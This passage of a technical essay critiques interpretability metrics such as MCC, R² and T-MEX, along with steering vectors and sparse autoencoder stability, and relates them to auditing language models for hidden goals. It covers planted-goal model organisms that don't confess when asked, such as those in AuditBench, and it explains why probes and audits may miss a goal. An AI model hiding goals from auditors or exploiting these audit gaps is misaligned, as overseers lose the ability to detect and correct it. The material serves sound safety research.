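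Suppose someone searches 10,000 learned features for the one that correlates best with a label on 100 texts. If the features are pure noise, the approximate formula gives an expected best correlation of √(2 ln(10,000) / 100), or 0.43, and a more exact calculation for Gaussian features gives about 0.39. A correlation of 0.4 would therefore be no evidence of a match.

Joshi and colleagues report bounds of 0.21, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.68 for ratios m/n of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, which the formula gives for ten random numbers and 100, 50, 20 and 10 samples. They observed higher scores at the same ratios, about 0.3, 0.5, 0.83 and 0.95, and attribute the difference to the approximation being loose for small samples. They conclude that MCC is unreliable whenever m/n is above about 0.1.

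That threshold is a poor guide because the formula doesn't depend on the ratio alone. Ten candidates with 100 samples give 0.21, but 1,000 candidates with 10,000 samples, at the same ratio, give only 0.04. The number of samples matters far more than the number of candidates. Computing the score of a null encoder directly is safer. For the iVAE simulations we described earlier, with five variables and 40,000 samples, the formula gives less than 0.01, so chance can't explain their scores above 0.95.

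R² avoids the problem because it measures errors on recordings the probe has not seen. The same fix works for MCC. If we choose the matching on one set of recordings and compute the correlations on a separate set of 100, random numbers give an average absolute correlation of only about 0.08, however many candidates we searched.

### Testing which variables a number depends on

When the true variables are correlated, Joshi and colleagues advise using R² rather than MCC. But R² can't test an elementwise claim, so following this advice may mean testing a different claim. For a linear mixture, we can instead reverse the regression and predict each recovered number from all the true variables. For ẑ₁, this gives weights of 1 for the coin and 0.5 for the exit, unless the two are perfectly correlated.

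Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The third pillar of causal analysis?*, generalize this idea to nonlinear relations. Their score, T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity), starts from a measurement model, which lists the true variables that each recovered number is supposed to depend on. The list can come from a theorem or from the needs of a particular use. The algorithm has three steps:

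1. For each recovered number and each true variable, test whether the two are independent given all the other true variables.
2. Record a dependence wherever the test rejects independence.
3. Count the pairs for which the result differs from the measurement model.

The best possible T-MEX score is 0. In our mixture, suppose we claim that ẑ₁ depends only on the coin and ẑ₂ only on the exit. Among recordings with the same closeness to the coin, ẑ₁ still changes with the exit, so the claim about ẑ₁ fails. The claim about ẑ₂ fails in the same way. With enough data, T-MEX is 2 whether the correlation is 0 or 0.9.

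Unlike MCC, the measurement model can also describe a block, by listing several variables for one number. T-MEX counts a listed dependence as an error if it is absent, so theorems that only *permit* a dependence, such as those on surrounding parents, need more care.

Even perfect recovery doesn't guarantee a score of 0, since each test can err. If the tests wrongly reject independence with probability α and detect a real dependence with probability β, the expected score of a correct model is at most

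α × (pairs listed as independent) + (1 − β) × (pairs listed as dependent)

With ten variables, ten numbers and perfect detection, testing at α = 0.05 allows 4.5 errors on average, so Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests.

Their main simulation uses a hidden variable Z₁ that affects both a treatment and its outcome. Estimating the treatment's effect requires adjusting for Z₁ or any invertible function of it. They compared three encoders that each return one number, on 50 data sets of 4,096 samples.

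| Encoder | T-MEX | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fully trained | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B, barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C, output of A plus 0.2Z₂ − 0.1Z₃ | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

R² measures how well the encoder's single-number output predicts each variable. Encoder A's output depends only on Z₁, yet it predicts Z₂ and Z₃ well because they are correlated with Z₁. Encoder C predicts Z₂ and Z₃ worse than Encoder A does, even though its output depends on them. R² therefore doesn't show which variables the output depends on. T-MEX detected the contamination, and higher T-MEX scores went with larger errors in the estimated treatment effect.

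Yao and colleagues also applied T-MEX to videos of ants from a randomized experiment on how exposure to a pathogen affects grooming. They trained 2,400 classifiers to recognize grooming, kept those above 80 percent accuracy, and tested whether the predicted label still depended on the treatment once the true label was known. Classifiers that passed gave estimates of the treatment effect with less error on average (p = 0.0047). The paper calls this a strong correlation, but a small p-value does not show that a correlation is strong. The classifiers also shared videos and underlying image features, and many differed only in their random seed, so they are not independent evidence.

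T-MEX has other weaknesses. It counts wrong dependencies without measuring their size. Encoder C is only slightly contaminated, and Encoder B has barely learned Z₁, but C has the worse score. In another simulation, T-MEX was 1.01 when MCC and R² were both 1.00. Yao and colleagues present this as a failure of the older metrics. But an MCC that high means that the unwanted variable accounted for less than 0.1 percent of the recovered number's variance, which many uses could tolerate. (They also write that MCC would reach 1 for a linear mixture like ours. By the formula above, it does so only as the correlation becomes perfect.)

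The score also depends on which test of conditional independence is used. With a different test, Encoder B's score fell from 1.18 to 0.16, close to that of a correct model. T-MEX also doesn't check that a number preserves all the information about its variable. For example, a number that records only whether the agent is near the coin or far from it passes, because it depends only on the coin. Joshi and colleagues judge that T-MEX fails on omissions and extra numbers and partly satisfies the other two properties.

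Finding the correct causal graph can't replace any of these scores, because a method can find it even when a recovered number mixes variables. In 100 simulated models with three variables, Yao and colleagues made one recovered number a mixture of two variables, then ran a standard causal discovery method on the recovered numbers. The method returned the correct graph for 77 of the models.

### A procedure for reporting scores

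1. Write down the class you claim as a formula, along with the number of true variables and the number of recovered ones.
2. Choose the score that tests this class: Pearson MCC for order and scale, rank MCC for rising or falling elementwise functions, linear R² for an affine map, and T-MEX for a stated pattern of dependence.
3. Compute the same score for a null encoder with the same number of outputs and samples.
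4. Repeat the evaluation with true variables that are independent and with true variables that are correlated.
5. Report at least one score that can fail in a different way, and give the result for each variable as well as the average.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong when a theorem guarantees more than the usual score can test. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) prove that a contrastive method, which learns by telling related pairs of observations from unrelated ones, recovers the latent space up to a rotation or reflection. In their simulations, R² was at least 0.99 when the theorem's assumptions held, and fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the five mixing functions when one latent coordinate never changed within a pair. This is good evidence that the violated assumption matters. But R² would also be 1 if the encoder had stretched the latent space,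 so it can't confirm that the encoder preserved distances. They therefore also report an error for angles.

Step 4 would have exposed our mixture, whose MCC drops from 0.99 to 0.89 when the coin and the exit become independent. But a drop doesn't prove mixing, since an encoder trained only on levels with the coin near the exit may do badly on other levels because they are unfamiliar.

For step 5, testing an elementwise claim requires T-MEX or the reversed regression to detect mixing, and R² with a flexible probe to detect lost information, because rank MCC alone can miss both problems.

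### When nobody knows the true variables

All these scores need ground truth, which we don't have for a deployed model. Nobody has a list of a language model's true latent variables, if such a list exists, so we can't compute the MCC between them and the model's features. A high score in a simulation shows that a method can work when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold for the deployed model.

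One substitute is to compare separate training runs, as Nelson and colleagues did for language and image models. MCC measures how well the features of two models match. Two models can agree without having recovered the true features, and correlated features or small samples can inflate the score here too.

Another is to use human labels in place of the true variables, as the ant study did. Errors in the labels then limit the score. If the labels for closeness to the coin have a correlation of 0.9 with the real value, and their errors are random, perfect recovery scores 0.90. Our mixture at a correlation of 0.9 scores 0.89, so the two are practically indistinguishable. T-MEX is even more vulnerable, because holding a noisy exit label fixed does not hold the exit itself fixed. The coin label still carries some information about the exit, so a number that depends only on the exit can appear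 to depend on the coin as well.

Labels at least let us compute a baseline. If we shuffle them among the recordings and score the model again, we get the score expected by chance for the same features and number of samples.

Many researchers measure performance on a task instead. Zaliaduonis and colleagues trained linear probes to classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found higher accuracy when the training pairs varied in more ways, as their theory suggests. They describe this as a sanity check, not a test of identifiability, because the photographs come without true latent coordinates. An accurate probe shows only that the class of an image is linearly decodable. To learn whether the model *uses* a feature, we have to change the feature and observe how the model responds, though such tests have their own ambiguities.

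## What detecting, steering and verifying a model's goals each require

Suppose we suspect that a language model has a hidden goal, such as making its users dependent on it. We may want to detect when the goal is active, steer the model by changing the goal's strength, or verify that the model doesn't have the goal. These uses tolerate different ambiguities, so a method that works for one can fail for another.

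### Detecting a goal from labelled examples

Detection demands the least, provided we have some recordings in which we know the goal was active and some in which we know it wasn't. A detector gives each recording a score and raises an alarm above some threshold. As we lower the threshold, it catches more of the active recordings but also flags more of the inactive ones. The ROC curve plots the share of active recordings it catches against the share of inactive ones it flags. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a random active recording scores higher than a random inactive one, counting ties as half:

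AUC = P(v⁺ > v⁻) + ½ · P(v⁺ = v⁻)

where v⁺ is the score of the active recording and v⁻ that of the inactive one.

Applying an increasing function h to the scores leaves the AUC unchanged, because h(v⁺) > h(v⁻) exactly when v⁺ > v⁻. A decreasing function reverses every comparison and turns the AUC into 1 − AUC. For example, suppose three active recordings score 2, 5 and 6, and three inactive ones score 1, 3 and 4. The active recording scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Cubing the scores keeps it at 0.78, while reversing their signs lowers it to 0.22.

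The reversed detector is just as useful once we know it is reversed, and we can learn this from a few labels. If the AUC is 0.78, a majority vote over eleven independent labelled pairs gives the wrong sign only about 2 percent of the time. Detection therefore works even when the goal variable is only ordinal.

With labels, detection only requires a function that computes the goal's strength from all the recovered numbers, so the variables don't need to be separate either. Such a function exists for every invertible map. The equivalence class affects only how hard the function is to find and how many labels that takes.

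Detecting information in a network's activations (the numbers that a layer passes on) doesn't show that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this with a version of the language model BERT whose weights were set at random. A simple probe on its activations still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The random network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations preserved information about the words, and the probe learned to predict sentiment from that. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomized network and measuring how much better the trained network does.

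### Reading a variable and changing it

Steering changes a model's activations from h to h + αv while the model runs, where v is a vector and α is the strength. To steer a goal, we need a direction that has a known effect on the goal and no effect on other variables, and a scale that relates the size of the shift to the size of the effect.

A probe doesn't generally supply that direction. In the second laboratory's embedding from the section on linear mixtures, (c + e, c − e, c + t), the probe weights for closeness to the coin were (½, ½, 0). Adding these weights to the embedding of our running state, (7, −3, 3), gives (7.5, −2.5, 3), which corresponds to a closeness of 2.5 to the coin and 5 to the exit, with 0.5 units of time left. This moves the agent closer to the coin but also halves its remaining time. Adding (1, 1, 1) instead changes only closeness to the coin, from 2 to 3. However,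 (1, 1, 1) would be a poor probe for that closeness, because it returns 3c + t.

If the embedding is Lz + b, the weights that read a variable are a row of L⁻¹, and the vector that changes it is a column of L. The row and column point the same way for every variable only if the columns of L are perpendicular to each other.

Labels for the goal alone can reveal the row but not the column. Contrastive activation addition, the usual way to compute a steering vector, averages the difference in activations between pairs of contrasting inputs. This gives the right column only if no other variable changes on average within the pairs. If the agent has one more unit of time whenever it is one unit closer to the coin, the average difference is (1, 1, 2), and adding it changes both variables. So steering under linear recovery also requires labels for the other variables, or pairs that hold them fixed.

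A variable we can read may still give us no control over the model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in a model's activations but not aligned with its output, so steering has no effect. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering's success also varies with the prompt template, the data set and the layer.

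### Different vectors with the same effect

When steering works, it is tempting to conclude that the vector *is* the model's representation of the goal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't support this. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the output logits change with the activations. For a small shift,

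logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ to the steering vector v doesn't change its effect. The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space. For example, if the output depends only on the first two of three activations, steering with (1, 2, 0) or (1, 2, 9) produces the same output.

The argument is valid, but it requires a null space, and a language model need not have an exact one, because its logits far outnumber its activations. At the last hidden layer, the diversity condition of Roeder and colleagues rules one out, because it makes the unembeddings span every dimension. The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to lie in its null space for every prompt. It is more plausible that many directions have weak effects than no effect.

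Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space by counting the directions in which activations vary noticeably over 200 prompts. At one layer they count 57 of 4,096 directions for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B. But if each prompt supplies one activation vector, as their notation implies, 200 prompts can show variation in at most 199 directions, so the count had to be small. A direction in which activations vary little may still affect the output when we push along it. They acknowledge they haven't shown that these low-variation directions match the null space of J.

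### Testing the evidence for equivalence

In their main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered the same two models towards five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They built each steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, added to it a random perpendicular vector of length one, and had classifiers score the generated text. They measured the change in scores with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

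They also compared v with a vector from a different method, the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, but d was only 0.19.

The paper doesn't report the length of v. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length one turns it by less than 6 degrees, so we would expect the sum to have a similar effect to v whether or not there is a null space. An appendix uses added vectors as long as v. These moved the logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as steering had, whereas a vector in the null space wouldn't move them at all.

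The appendix emphasizes that adding the random vector to v changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as *replacing* v with a random vector. But replacing v also removes v's effect. Suppose v moves the logits by a distance a, and a random vector moves them by b in a perpendicular direction. The expected ratio of the two changes is then b/√(a² + b²), which is below 1 even without a null space and equals 0.71 when a and b are equal.

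The comparison of the two sentiment vectors doesn't include scores without steering, so the outputs may be similar because neither vector changed the sentiment much. The direction of greatest variation also has no natural sign, and the paper gives no rule for choosing one. If both vectors do steer equally well, the result is remarkable, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.54 can have the same first-order effect only if at least 77 percent of each vector's squared length has no first-order effect. Scores without steering and with each vector reversed would show whether the vectors steer sentiment and in which direction.

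With 100 test prompts per condition, the standard error of d is about 0.14 if the scores are independent. A measured value of 0.19 is then compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.09 and 0.47. Chance alone would produce an average absolute d of about 0.11, so the averages of 0.119 and 0.131 suggest that the short random vectors did almost nothing. But to conclude that two vectors are equivalent, we also have to compare d with the effect of steering, because a difference of 0.13 is large if v shifts the trait by only 0.2.

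In another test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these values to the higher variance of the classifier scores, but d divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance would make d smaller.

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measure how sharply a model's behavioural loss curves as the steering vector changes in each direction. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the sharpest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the flattest. Taking the 15 sharpest directions out of a steering vector typically removes only 1 to 5 percent of its squared length and leaves a cosine above 0.974 with the original, but it changes the text the model generates. Adding a random vector has little effect because it falls mostly along flat directions, but a much smaller change along a sharp direction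 can alter the model's behaviour. The cosine between two steering vectors is therefore a poor test of whether they are equivalent.

If several vectors have the same effect on every prompt we care about, we can steer with any of them, but that effect doesn't identify one of them as *the* goal direction. The ambiguity can also mislead a detector at the same layer. Adding a null-space vector v₀ to the activation h changes the score of a probe with weights w from w · h to w · h + w · v₀, which can trigger the detector without changing the model's output.

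### Separate features with shared effects

Sparse autoencoders may offer better targets for steering, because their features often seem to follow one concept each. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those concepts can also be steered separately. The researchers generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy), then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features followed a single concept by the usual correlational scores, although capturing a concept fully generally took about ten features.

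They then picked the feature that correlated best with each value of a concept, such as "past tense", and set that feature to five times its highest normal activation. Probes on the last layer measured the change in the log-odds of every value. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended value by the sum of the effects on values of other concepts. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the correlation between concepts in the training data.

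These scores look worse than they are, because each feature can affect seven to nine unrelated values. A score of 0.84 means the average side effect is roughly 15 percent of the intended effect, while a score of 0.25 means it is about half. Sparse shift autoencoders, which are supported by a theorem, averaged between 0.29 and 0.50. Ordinary autoencoders that keep only the strongest features active did better, averaging between 0.45 and 0.84.

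When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the effects added up almost exactly (R² of at least 0.98). This doesn't show that the features are independent. In the second laboratory's embedding, raising the first number by 1 raises closeness to the coin and to the exit by ½ each and lowers the time left by ½, yet these effects add exactly to those of any other shift because the mixing is linear. Additive effects do suggest combining several features so that their side effects cancel, as (1, 1, 1) does in the maze.

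Some of the side effects may come from steering the wrong features. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the features that respond to a concept in the input hardly overlap with those that control it in the output. They also measured outcomes with probes, not from the text the models wrote. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that correlational scores for separation don't predict selective steering.

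### Whether retraining finds the same features

If we attach an alarm or a steering rule to an autoencoder's feature, we want to find that feature again after retraining the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features recurred. They conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of what the model truly uses.

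In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

The gap between 75 and 30 percent comes partly from the definition of a match. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the vector that each feature adds to the reconstruction, and count a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose, describes a stricter criterion. The weights that detect each feature must also match, and both comparisons must pair the same features. The models and the numbers of features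 also differ.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features together span much the same subspace in every run. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 shared a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a typical feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. This is block recovery, with the plane as the block. In GPT-2, however, the subspace of the unstable features has an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the whole activation space, so two such subspaces would overlap considerably even if they were unrelated.

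More training didn't eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. Most of these features respond to rare surface patterns such as punctuation or word fragments, and removing them barely affects the model's predictions on ordinary text. But a hidden goal may be active just as rarely, and its effect on the average prediction could be just as small.

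Some properties are reproducible even when individual features are not. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations. Features from different autoencoder runs had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35 after matching, but a measure of how causal effects are localized stayed stable when the networks themselves were retrained. Checking stability also helps expose spurious features. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred, although automatically generated explanations of them could still score well.

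Theorems can offer more than agreement between runs. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, assume that activations are a linear mixture of concepts that influence each other sparsely, within a token and from one token to the next. If these concepts also vary enough, they are identifiable up to order and scale. However, the theorem is about the variables behind the data, which may not be the variables the network uses.

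### Verifying that a goal is absent

Here, a goal counts as absent if changing it while holding everything else fixed would never change what the model does in the situations we care about. To verify that a goal is absent, we have to recover every relevant variable. If the encoder has lost the goal variable, failing to find the goal is no evidence that it is absent, and some metrics don't detect lost factors. Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 autoencoders reproduced about 89 percent of the variance in the activations. A goal variable could lie in the other 11 percent, where a search through the features would not find it.

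When we want to rule out a goal, isolating its variable can matter less than having a block of variables that fully contains it. If the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the block, it doesn't depend on any variable inside it. Dependence on the block is harder to interpret. The maze agent needs the block containing the coin and exit variables to find its way out, so its dependence on that block alone doesn't tell us whether it also pursues the coin.

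Removing one suspicious feature and seeing no change isn't enough either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses overdetermination, in which several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Suppose a network stores the weight of the coin twice and acts on the larger copy. Deleting either copy changes nothing because the network then uses the other, so we would have to delete both to see the effect.

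The table compares the three uses across the main classes. We assume a perfect fit, along with labels or other outside facts that let us find the goal. For the last column, we also assume that no relevant variable is missing and that we test all the situations we care about.

| What remains open | Detect the goal | Steer the goal | Verify that the goal has no influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, sign and scale | Yes: labels show which number to read and which end is high | Yes: labels also supply the unit, so equal shifts have equal effects | Yes: we can vary the goal's number and hold the others fixed |
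| Elementwise functions | Yes: the order survives, and so does the AUC | Partly: only the goal changes, but equal shifts have unequal effects | Yes: a variable without influence has none on any scale |
| An invertible matrix | Yes: a linear probe undoes the mixing | Yes, if we can also hold the other variables fixed to find the right column | Only after we undo the matrix, since one number may contain several variables |
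| Mixing within a block | Yes, but the probe may need many labels | Only by copying the whole block from another recording, which may change its other members | Yes if behaviour ignores the block; otherwise another member may be responsible |
| Mixing of the goal with one of its causes, which has a clean number of its own | Yes: a probe can correct for the cause | Yes: shifting the goal's number leaves the cause alone | Yes: we can vary the goal's number and hold the cause's fixed |
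| Directions of causal arrows between named variables | Yes: we can already read the goal | Only if the goal affects behaviour in every graph in the class | Only if the effect is zero in every graph in the class |

In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues propose blockwise recovery for steering. This is enough to move a group of related concepts together, but not to change one goal without changing its neighbours.

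### Matching claims about refusal to the evidence

Refusal is a convenient test case because we can observe directly whether a model declines a harmful request or complies. Joshi and colleagues use it to show what each kind of evidence supports. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that goes too far |
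|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Replacing these activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| For one jailbroken prompt, a particular change would have made the model refuse | The change would have worked in this run | The same change works for other prompts |

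The rows correspond to association, intervention and counterfactuals, the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual evidence exceptionally hard to obtain. But we can repeat a network's run with the same prompt and random numbers, while we can't repeat a patient's treatment under the same conditions. Deciding which other variables should stay fixed when we change "refusal" is still difficult.

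A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. This finding depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without any causal meaning.

We can apply the same table to a hidden goal. A probe that predicts when the model flatters its user supports a claim about decodability, and a steering vector that reduces the flattery supports a claim about control under the tested conditions. None of the three kinds of evidence establishes that the goal is absent, because that claim covers prompts and interventions nobody has tried.

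### Auditing without an identifiability theorem

Much of this may seem unnecessary if a method works in practice. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view that researchers should choose test tasks where success would bring them closer to their real aim, and judge methods by their results.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests how well an AI agent can find hidden behaviours in language models. It uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties or opposition to AI regulation. The models don't confess when asked directly. The agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. White-box tools, which look at the model's internals, sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the target. Some tools that performed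 well on their own didn't improve the agent's results.

This is good evidence for the pragmatic view of detection. An auditor who finds a prompt that reliably elicits the hidden behaviour has shown that the behaviour exists, whatever coordinates are used to describe the model's latent space. But the result depends on how the model was trained. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and better adversarial training made the audit harder.

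*How to train your model organism* (2026) studies model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw, in this case a gender or race bias in a clinical setting. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often a black-box audit succeeded (a correlation of 0.79). A high success rate on such models may therefore be weak evidence that audits would work on a model that doesn't state its goal.

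Joshi and colleagues answer the pragmatic view by arguing that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail on the real problem. Their argument is strongest when an audit finds nothing. Suppose we believe that one model in ten has a certain goal, and that our audit detects 80 percent of planted goals, with no false alarms. If it detects goals that arise in ordinary training at the same rate, a clean audit lowers the probability that the model has the goal from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If it detects only 20 percent of them, the probability is still about 8 percent.
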